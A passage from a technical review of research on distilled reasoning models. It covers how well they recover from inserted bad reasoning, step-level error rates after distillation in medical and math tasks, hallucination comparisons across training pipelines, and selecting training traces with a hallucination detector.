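| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 32.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B plus reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 61.5 | 82.4 |
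| DeepMath-1.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B plus reinforcement learning | 54.8 | 71.5 | 88.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 16.5 | 33.4 |

Recovery averages 74.9% across all models. AM-Thinking-32B has the highest benchmark average but the second-lowest recovery, so being good at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee recovery. LIMO-32B had the lowest recovery, though this may be partly luck. When Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 selected traces, recovery varied widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. It varied much less in models trained on 8,000 traces or more.

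The type of training doesn't predict recovery either. Recovery rates for the ten models trained only by imitation range from 29.3% to 98.4% and average 76.8%, while the two models trained by reinforcement learning without distillation average 75.8%.

Comparing students with their own teachers is more informative. Both OpenThinker3 models recovered more often than their teacher, QwQ-32B, and all three distilled Qwen3 models recovered more often than Qwen3-32B, one of their two teachers. The same was true on programming problems, where the OpenThinker3 models recovered 78.2% and 74.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for QwQ-32B. If distillation always passed on the wording of checks without the ability to catch errors, these students should have done worse than their teachers.

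DeepSeek's four students recovered less often than every other distilled model except LIMO-32B. Li and Goyal didn't run this test on R1, so the students may have inherited this weakness from R1 or acquired it in training.

### What an off-topic passage tests

To recover in this test, a model has to notice that its reasoning trace has switched to a different problem. Noticing a multiplication error in a trace that stays on the tile problem is a different task, and probably a harder one.

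Recovery depends heavily on where the insertion falls. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the insertion came at the very start, but 90.5% of the time when it came 60% of the way through. Models usually begin a trace by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that later reasoning depends on that restatement. When they repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace, R1-Qwen-32B recovered 74.5% of the time after an insertion at the start and 84.7% on average. They report that every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B exceeded 83.5%, although their results show 79.0% for QwQ-32B and exactly 83.5% for Qwen3-32B. Many failures in the main test therefore seem to come from losing track of the question rather than from an inability to recognise bad reasoning.

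The restatement can't explain all of the score changes, so something else must have differed between the two runs. A trace cut 80% of the way through should already include its first paragraph, but the scores changed there too. R1-Qwen-1.5B rose from 62.0% to 84.0%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0%.

Other variations suggest the differences between models are real. Li and Goyal replaced the model's own text with text from five other models, and the scores stayed much the same. They also doubled the length of the insertion, using a separate set of questions for each model. Across the four positions tested at both lengths, R1-Qwen-1.5B's average fell from 36.1% to 22.3%, while Qwen3-1.7B's stayed at about 72%.

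Li and Goyal also ran a companion test, which they call guidability, that inserts good reasoning instead of bad. They took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with the first part of a stronger model's correct trace. On a shared set of mathematics problems, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2%. When R1-Qwen-1.5B received 80% of the stronger model's trace, that part already contained the correct answer in 46.2% of cases, yet the model gave the correct answer in only 43.0%. It must have abandoned some correct answers, which is the opposite mistake to accepting a wrong one.

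### Changing only the teacher

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show whether students inherit their teachers' weaknesses. Li and Goyal therefore ran a controlled experiment with three teachers of the same size and similar benchmark scores: AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers poorly, and QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which recover much better. They collected traces from each teacher on about 8,000 mathematics problems and kept only the traces with correct answers. They then trained separate Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on each teacher's traces and tested them on MATH500 at intervals during training.

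The students reached similar benchmark and guidability scores whichever teacher they had. But after step 300, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than the others at both sizes (p ≤ 0.005), and the gap appeared at all insertion points. An appendix to the first version of the paper, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), describes the same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student, where the gap was significant at every checkpoint.

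This is the strongest evidence so far that a weakness in handling bad reasoning can pass from teacher to student. The students started from the same models and became about equally good at mathematics, so the difference very likely comes from the traces. Keeping only traces that ended in the correct answer didn't prevent the transfer.

It is less clear what in the traces caused the weakness. Li and Goyal attribute it to the teacher's style of reasoning, arguing that the training data contained no errors. However, they selected traces by their final answers, so some errors may have remained in the reasoning. The traces may also differ in how often they contain a false start that is later corrected. If AM-Thinking seldom writes such passages, its students had few examples to imitate. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter student can't share its starting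 weights with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

The result also comes from only one teacher with poor recovery, AM-Thinking. Testing three sizes of student confirmed that its traces have this effect, but can't show that teachers in general pass on poor recovery. AM-Thinking also stands out much less outside mathematics. On programming problems, it recovered 43.0% of the time, close to Qwen3-32B's 46.8% and QwQ-32B's 47.9%. Li and Goyal tested the new students only on mathematics.

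### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Li and Goyal's next experiment bears directly on Sun and colleagues' hypothesis. They took AM-Thinking's 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students at step 400, when imitation had stopped helping, and trained them with GRPO on the mathematics problems. Recovery rose by between 15.3 and 28.9 points, while benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. The gap between these students and the other teachers' students disappeared.

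Two of the 15 existing models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, provide independent support. Both are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning. They recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original, and also did better on programming problems (65.1% and 74.6%, compared with 40.6%).

These results are evidence against the idea that outcome rewards cause bad checking. In the controlled experiment, students trained by imitation recovered poorly from errors, and training with an outcome reward corrected this. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation trains a model only on successful reasoning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model makes its own mistakes and is rewarded when it recovers. Useful checks would then stay correlated with right answers, which GRPO requires in order to reinforce them. Small models make many mistakes, so they would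 have many chances to learn to recover.

The hypothesis could still be right, because Li and Goyal measured final answers rather than individual checks, and the reward may have increased both useful and useless checks. Some of the improvement could also come from solving the problems more reliably. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 16.1% of the problems that it normally solved once in eight attempts and on 58.9% of those it solved every time. AM-Thinking-32B went through reinforcement learning on 54,000 mathematics and programming questions and still recovers only a third of the time. It has no recovery score from before that stage, so the reward could have raised its recovery rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

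A smaller experiment found no benefit from an outcome reward. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with one subtle error for each of 100 problems. In one example, the step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. A simple plausibility check would expose the error, because the faulty formula gives 252 degrees for the seven-sided polygon in the question, and the angle must be less than 180.

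The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and an outcome reward. Its accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 31% to 41%, but on problems with a planted error it went from 20% to 19%. The standard error on 100 problems is about 4 points, so the one-point drop is too small to support the team's interpretation that such training makes models more susceptible to errors. Still, getting better at mathematics does not appear to have improved the model's recovery from planted errors.

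This training was very light, with 150 steps and two attempts per problem. The 1,024-token output limit also left the model little room to start again. Unlike Li and Goyal, Amjith and colleagues didn't restrict the test to problems the model could solve, so many of the model's failures may have nothing to do with the planted error. They distinguish calculation errors from reasoning errors when training other versions of the model, but they report the test results for both kinds together, so we can't tell which kind the models catch less often.

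### Smaller and more realistic errors

Distilled models look much more robust in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. This study covers nine models on problems in mathematics, science and logic that all of them had solved. It cut each model's trace at one of five points and applied one of seven changes:

- a correct next step written by another model
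- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters scattered through the last step
- an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- a plausible but wrong next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening sentence of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then generated eight continuations, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models had near-perfect scores for most of the changes.

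The size of the insertion probably explains much of the contrast with Li and Goyal's results, since a single off-topic sentence is easier to abandon than a fifth of a complete trace. But the wrong steps and invented facts are closer to the errors that checking is meant to catch, and the larger distilled models usually recovered from them.

In a harder version on logic problems, the team inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. These are the percentages of right answers for four of DeepSeek's students and for QwQ-32B:

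| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

DeepSeek trained its four students on the same traces, so they had the same checks to imitate. The smallest learned the wording of these checks, since Zhu and colleagues found that it reconsidered its reasoning in almost every case. Yet it recovers far less often than the others. Some of its failures may only reflect unreliable problem solving, but a lack of checking phrases does not explain its low recovery rate. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened its traces by 665%, the largest increase in the study.

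Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's altered trace. When the 1.5-billion-parameter student continued QwQ-32B's traces, it was robust on 67.1% of problems, hardly more than the 65.3% on its own traces. QwQ-32B reached 97.1% on the student's traces. Recovery here depended almost entirely on the model continuing the trace, rather than on the trace's quality.

A model trained by imitation can produce reasoning that has the right form but makes the wrong judgement. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this in a model trained on search traces, and attributes it to the model learning the verdict of an elimination step as just another token.

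### Distillation and reinforcement learning at the same size

Teachers are usually much larger than their students, so comparing them mixes the effects of training with those of size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B allow a fairer comparison because both are Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by imitation alone, while Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning.

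QwQ-32B usually does better than the distilled model. After five wrong steps, 0.9% of its answers were wrong, compared with 5.3% for the distilled model. In Li and Goyal's main test, it recovered 79.7% of the time, compared with 69.8%. But when the opening paragraph was kept, the distilled model did better, with 84.7% compared with 79.0% for QwQ-32B.

Von Recum and colleagues also used the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark to test whether models can find the first wrong step in a finished piece of reasoning. This test measures error detection more directly, because a model can't succeed by ignoring the faulty text and solving the problem again.

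| Type of reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 86.3 | 94.6 |
| Matching brackets | 42.4 | 66.7 |
| Logical deduction | 31.4 | 66.9 |
| Sorting words | 30.7 | 53.2 |

The two models find arithmetic errors almost equally well, but the distilled model does much worse on logical deduction. Its score on that task was below that of GPT-4, an older model not trained for long reasoning, which scored 40.7% when given a few worked examples. This suggests that a distilled model can recover from many errors without being good at locating them.

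The difference may not be due to reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B is also better at math, with a benchmark average of 80.5 compared with 72.3, and the two companies used different data. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model both ways on the same problems would be a cleaner test.

### Recovery without training for reasoning

Models have some ability to recover from errors before either kind of training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, each of which wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced a small error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model finished the solution. Only QwQ-32B Preview and R1 were reasoning models. The table shows accuracy for five of the seven.

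| Model | School problems, no error | School problems, with error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The larger ordinary models still solved around half of the altered problems, sometimes with an explicit "Wait a minute". Part of a distilled model's recovery may therefore come from the model it started from. The starting model can't explain the differences between AM-Thinking's students and the others, because the others started from the same models.

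R1 lost very little accuracy when small errors were placed in its reasoning, so DeepSeek's distilled models had a teacher that was good at recovering from them. Silver and colleagues didn't test any of those models, and they acknowledge that errors introduced by another model may be unusually easy to notice.

### When the wording helps

The wording of a trace can also affect whether a model catches errors. When Silver and colleagues gave QwQ-32B Preview a faulty opening written by a different model, its accuracy on the school problems was 24.0%, compared with 66.4% when the opening was an altered version of its own. They found that it often failed to start its usual self-questioning after text in an unfamiliar style. R1 was hardly affected, scoring 87.0% and 89.3% in the same two conditions.

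Von Recum and colleagues observed something similar with paraphrases. Expressions of doubt normally make up about 15% of the sentences in a trace, and they became more common after most of the other changes. Paraphrasing cut them to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident tone. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though the paraphrase was supposed to preserve all the information. Missing content could explain part of the loss, since an automated judge rated 7% of a sample of paraphrased mathematics traces as not equivalent to the originals.

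The team also tried adding the word "Wait" immediately after each change on the logic problems. After an off-topic sentence near the start of a trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which models were robust by an average of 20.5 points. After a wrong step or an invented fact, the gain was about one point or less, but most models had little room to improve on those errors, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The word seems most useful for getting a model back to the question, and there is little sign that it helps a model identify what is wrong with a step.

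## Wrong steps and invented facts in distilled models

Inserting an error into a trace shows whether a distilled model can recover from it, but not how many errors the model makes on its own. To measure that, researchers have to check each step of its ordinary traces, ideally both before and after distillation. Finding more errors afterwards would not show whether the student copied them from its teacher.

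### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

Jiang, Peng and colleagues made such a comparison in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), using multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off, so its traces were explanations of a few steps rather than the long traces of a model like R1. The team kept only traces that ended in the correct answer and used LoRA to train the student on them.

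Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, then judged one of the student's traces for each of 1,273 test questions. It received the question, the correct answer and a single step, without the rest of the trace. It was instructed to ignore tone and cautious wording and to label the facts in the step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labelled correct or wrong.

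Distillation improved the student's answers. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one attempt per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the most common of 64 answers counted. But the error rate of the steps also rose:

| Questions | Number | Before distillation (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Answered correctly both times | 784 | 22.1 | 37.5 |
| Answered wrongly both times | 207 | 49.4 | 74.8 |

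The second row matters most for developers who reuse such traces as training data, because an answer filter would keep all of them even though more than a third of the judged steps are wrong.

Answer accuracy and step accuracy can move in opposite directions because a multiple-choice answer depends on little of the trace. For 123 of the 159 questions that the majority vote newly got right, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer. A modest shift towards that option was enough to change the result, whether or not the student could justify the answer.

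The error rate rose because the traces had more wrong steps and fewer correct ones. Across the 784 questions, wrong steps per trace rose from 1.8 to 2.3 on average, or about 28%, while correct steps fell from 6.2 to 3.8. The loss of correct steps accounts for more than half of the increase in the error rate. A student that leaves out safe statements, such as a summary of the patient's symptoms, will have a higher error rate even if it makes no more mistakes.

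### How far to trust the judge

A judge that is given the correct answer might be too strict about steps that consider other answers, so Jiang, Peng and colleagues repeated the audit on 500 questions without giving the judge the answer. The error rate still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

This control did change the result for one kind of step, those that propose or weigh a diagnosis. In the main audit, their error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, by far the largest increase. When the judge wasn't given the answer, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. A judge given the diagnosis of appendicitis may mark "this could be an ovarian cyst" as an error, although a careful doctor would consider that possibility.

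Correction and backtracking steps are the closest thing in this study to checks. After distillation, they increased slightly from 6.8% to 8.2% of all steps, and more of them contained errors. Error rates rose by between 15.6 and 20.4 percentage points for every kind of reasoning step except proposed diagnoses. Having more corrections but less reliable ones is what one would expect if the student had learned the wording of corrections better than their content.

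There are three reasons for caution. The team identified these steps by keywords such as "wait", "reconsider" and "however", but many sentences with "however" don't correct anything. Two other judges agreed less about these steps than about any other kind for which the team reports agreement. Finally, the judge evaluated each step alone, so it could check whether a correction was true but not whether it fixed an earlier mistake or spoiled something that was right.

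The evidence that errors increased after distillation is stronger than the evidence for how much they increased. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% when judged by GLM-4-32B, a smaller judge, and from 18.2% to 26.0% when judged by Hunyuan-A13B. Both models gave no verdict on more than half of the steps, and the increase almost disappears if all of those count as correct. A large gap remained after rewriting the steps to swap the two versions' styles, and also after dividing the traces into equal blocks of words. A clinical expert who judged 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the steps from before distillation, 40.7% of those from after it, and 2.4% of the teacher's. This check was small and used only one expert, but it is the only part of the audit that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement.

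The student used cautious words about as often as before, even though its steps had become much less reliable. Steps with cautious words were still about 24 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, so readers could use these words to spot weaker steps within a trace, but not to judge the trace's overall quality.

The student's internal activations may still carry information about which steps are wrong. A simple classifier using these activations predicted the judge's error labels about equally well before and after distillation (AUC 0.83 and 0.82). Part of this performance came from step position, since later steps contain more errors.

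### Where the effect appears

The team repeated the experiment with other students on 500 of the questions:

| Student | Accuracy (%) | Wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |

The three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters started far apart, but all ended up with accuracy between 45% and 50%. Training may bring a student to the accuracy it can manage when it writes in the teacher's style. This would explain why the steps improved for Mistral-7B, which started below that level, and got worse for the other two, which started above it.

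Outside medicine, the effect was small or absent. On school science questions, the error rate went from 9.2% to 8.6%. On school mathematics, it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but the teacher's traces had an error rate of 8.8%, already higher than the student's starting rate. Jiang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's manner. Much of the evidence about distilled reasoning models comes from mathematics, where a wrong step is more likely to make the answer wrong.

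Models that aren't distilled also reach right answers through wrong steps. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, studied three ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model. In one example, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, which should give 16, but it miscalculates the product as 12, the right answer.

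Those percentages depend on a strict threshold. Advani had language models score each step from 0 to 1 and counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8, so one wrong step in four is enough to make a trace count as flawed. Even so, the percentages show why a distilled model's error rate needs to be compared with a baseline.

### Long traces that fail

Some distilled models produce long traces that never reach a usable answer. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, tested DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model on logic puzzles. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, which a program then checks. It solved 96% of the puzzles when its output was among the shortest tenth, and none when its output was among the longest tenth. They attribute this to long reasoning going off course.

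But the difficulty of the puzzles could produce almost the same pattern. The benchmark has four difficulty levels of equal size, and the student solved 98%, 67%, 8% and 4% of the puzzles in them. Helff and colleagues also report that harder puzzles generally take more tokens. If length had no effect, and every puzzle at one level needed a longer trace than every puzzle at the level below, the shortest two tenths of the traces would come only from the easiest puzzles, the third tenth would be half easiest and half second-easiest, and so on. The table compares the success rates this would produce with the actual ones, in percent.

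| Tenth of outputs, by length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96 | 87 | 87 | 80 | 42 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected from difficulty alone | 98 | 98 | 83 | 67 | 67 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The fit isn't perfect, and the gap in the fifth tenth suggests that trace length may have some effect. Even there, the cause could run the other way, because a model that hasn't found the rule may keep searching and produce a longer trace. Hu and colleagues describe research in which wrong answers often came with longer traces than right ones, which is consistent with both explanations. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing many traces for the same puzzle or stopping some of them early.

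Distillation clearly helped on these puzzles overall. Llama 3.3-70B, the model from which DeepSeek made this student, solved 90%, 22%, 1% and 0% at the four levels. However, it always wrote a rule in valid form, while the distilled model did so only 75% of the time. Some of the distilled model's long traces probably ended in repetition or broke off before it had stated a rule. Helff and colleagues describe loops and meaningless lists as a typical failure of distilled models, but their figure of 8% of outputs covers all models together. They didn't test the teacher, R1, so it isn't known whether it fails in the same way.

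### Facts and training pipelines

Unlike a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, a factual question depends on what the model remembers. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write long traces. They tested the models, without documents to consult, on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA and the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which were chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. Qwen3-32B judged the answers.

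The team grouped the models by training. Some had supervised training on traces followed by reinforcement learning, which the team regards as the full pipeline. Others had only reinforcement learning or only distillation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
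| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
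| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The average of the two scores fell for all five distilled models, by 9.6 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and by less than three points for each of the others.

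The pattern is suggestive, but the comparison isn't equally fair to all the groups. The distilled models were compared with a base model or, for some of them, a closely related one. R1 was compared with DeepSeek-V3, which had already been trained as an assistant, and Qwen3-32B was compared with the same model with reasoning switched off. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the released models they compared also differ in their data and length of training. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model that runs out of space or says it doesn't know scores the same as one that invents an answer.

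They describe two kinds of behaviour behind the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model tries what look like new approaches but keeps returning to the same faulty idea, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. One model, asked to recall a line from a television series, repeated the same invented quotation in slightly different words and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace.

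Flaw repetition resembles an ineffective check, since the model reconsiders without making progress. On TriviaQA, it occurred in 17.9% of a distilled Qwen model's wrong answers and 5.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. On SimpleQA, the figures were 9.7% and 5.6%. Mismatches were rare in both models, at 1.7% or less. DeepMath-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, had high rates of both flaw repetition (14.7% to 17.8%) and mismatches (more than 4%).

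The team tested only one model from each group, so these differences can't be attributed to the type of training. It's also unclear which distilled model they used, because they give its size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 32 billion in another. The two behaviours don't explain most of the errors, since at least 80% of the distilled model's wrong answers on TriviaQA showed neither.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the deeper cause is poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They measured confidence by how often ten attempts gave the same answer. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose by 0.015 and 0.073 in two distilled models. In the medical audit, however, distillation reduced calibration error from 0.096 to 0.034. The student model in that audit had trained on the same kind of question it was tested on, which may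 explain the difference.

They also claim that distilled models lose information about their own uncertainty. To show this, they trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. But nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracies are identical to the models' scores on TriviaQA. They may have printed the wrong figures, so this result is best set aside.

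### Why studies of hallucination disagree

Yao and colleagues' findings for the full pipeline conflict with Li and Ng's argument that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination, even after supervised training.

Both teams compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. R1 did better on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, where a model has to recall a fact. It did worse on Li and Ng's tests, whose questions invite a common misconception or offer a false answer next to a true one. Long reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it only partly recalls, while also giving it more opportunity to argue for a plausible false answer. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would fit both results and would mean that "hallucination" is too broad a word for what each team measured.

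In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the factual accuracy of distilled models mostly fell, by a modest amount. All of the models compared date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and small models that go through reinforcement learning after distillation may behave differently.

### Are the errors inherited?

A student model can make more errors after distillation without copying any from its teacher. If errors are inherited, the student should share its teacher's mistakes more often than it would have without that teacher, and a different teacher should lead to different mistakes.

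*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) is a good model for such a test. It studies programs that classify the sprays of particles produced in collisions, and compares each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the other did, and the mistakes were specifically those of its own teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added. These programs are not language models and write no reasoning, so the result shows only that distillation can pass on particular errors.

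Another way is to plant an error in the teacher, so that its source is certain. *ErrOPD* (2026) does this for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The teachers had to score eight items in a list, but their training made them stop after the seventh about a fifth of the time. Before distillation, the students had almost never made this mistake. The task involves no reasoning traces, but a similar design could plant a useless check or a false medical claim in a teacher.

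For language models that write traces, the closest comparison comes from the chemistry study, in which Aneesh and colleagues checked which of 5,000 reactions the teacher and two students got wrong. The teacher and the 8-billion-parameter student were both wrong on 27.3% of the reactions, compared with the 24.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. For the 27-billion-parameter student, the figures were 14.6% and 8.7%. This small excess does not prove that the students inherited the teacher's errors, because some reactions are hard for any model. The comparison also does not show whether the teacher and student gave the same wrong answer, and it includes no student trained without the teacher.

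None of these studies compares the wrong steps in a student's traces with those in its teacher's traces for the same questions, so the evidence for or against inherited reasoning errors is indirect.

Most of that evidence suggests that students don't simply copy their teachers' errors. In the medical audit, the teacher's steps had an error rate of 17.3%, compared with 30.6% for the student before training, so moving towards the teacher's rate would have improved the student. R1 was also more accurate on facts than DeepSeek-V3, yet most of R1's students were less accurate than their baselines. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments had already shown that a model trained only on correct traces can produce invalid ones.

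Jiang, Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on traces from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. When they audited Qwen3-14B as a student, before training, 31.5% of its steps were wrong, so it was probably a much less accurate teacher than DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet its student's error rate rose only to 41.1%, compared with 50.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2's student, which is the opposite of what we would expect if students copied their teachers' errors. This ordering depends on the judge, since there was almost no difference between the two students with Hunyuan-A13B as the judge.

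So the student's errors varied with the teacher, but in the opposite direction from what inheritance would predict. The best evidence that a weakness can pass from teacher to student is still Li and Goyal's experiment, where only the students of one teacher recovered poorly from bad reasoning, though that weakness was in handling errors rather than making them.

### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar style

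Alternatively, the student may learn to write like an expert without knowing what the expert knows. A large model might write that a certain drug is unsuitable because it prolongs a particular interval on an electrocardiogram. A small model trained on such sentences learns that an explanation should contain a specific mechanism, and if it doesn't know the right one, it supplies a plausible one. Before distillation, it might have written something vaguer and safer.

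The results for larger students fit this account. The error rate rose by 19 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 6 to 8 points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which presumably store more medical knowledge. Advani offers indirect support. Giving small models a passage with the relevant facts improved the quality of their steps on mathematics and factual questions, whereas asking them to criticise or verify their own reasoning, which can't supply missing facts, usually lowered it slightly.

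Training on another model's text may also do harm, whatever that text contains. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on a different model's answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Their scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions that needed no written reasoning. But some did much worse on mathematics problems that needed long reasoning, even when the model that wrote the answers was stronger. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

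The student seems to have taken on a style in which it reasons badly, while keeping its original ability. A small amount of further training on chat answers that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its performance. Starting a solution with some of the student's original text also helped. A Qwen3 model trained only on answers without reasoning lost little performance when it reasoned in its usual way during the test.

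This could explain why the weaker medical teacher did less harm. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the student and presumably writes more like it than DeepSeek-V3.2 does. But the fine-tuning experiments used chat responses instead of reasoning traces, and they measured answers, which got worse, while the medical student's answers improved. An unfamiliar style could still make individual claims less reliable without changing which of the four options the student chooses, but nobody has shown this for the medical student.

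The two explanations lead to different predictions. If style is the problem, briefly training the student on its own earlier text should bring its step error rate back towards 31%. If knowledge is the problem, giving the student the relevant facts should help more. The medical traces could also settle directly whether the student inherits false claims from its teacher. For each false claim in the teacher's traces, one could count how often the distilled student repeats it, then compare that rate with the rates for the student before training and for the weaker teacher's student.

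## What filtered data and other training methods change

If student models learn ineffective checks from their teachers' traces, training on different traces should produce different checks. Developers can select traces more carefully or generate them differently, and the results help show where the ineffective checks come from.

### Selecting traces with the hallucination detector

Sun and colleagues used RHD, their hallucination detector, to select training data. They took the 2,000 mathematics problems from their reinforcement learning experiment and kept the traces in which R1-14B, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, had reached the correct answer. They ranked these traces with RHD and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the best-ranked 20% or 50%. For comparison, they trained it on random samples of the same size and on all the traces.

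| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA diamond | GPQA main | GPQA extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| Random 20% | 0.504 | 0.100 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.242 |
| RHD's best 20% | 0.520 | 0.100 | 0.263 | 0.210 | 0.249 |
| Random 50% | 0.488 | 0.033 | 0.187 | 0.248 | 0.266 |
| RHD's best 50% | 0.516 | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| All traces | 0.488 | 0.100 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.214 |

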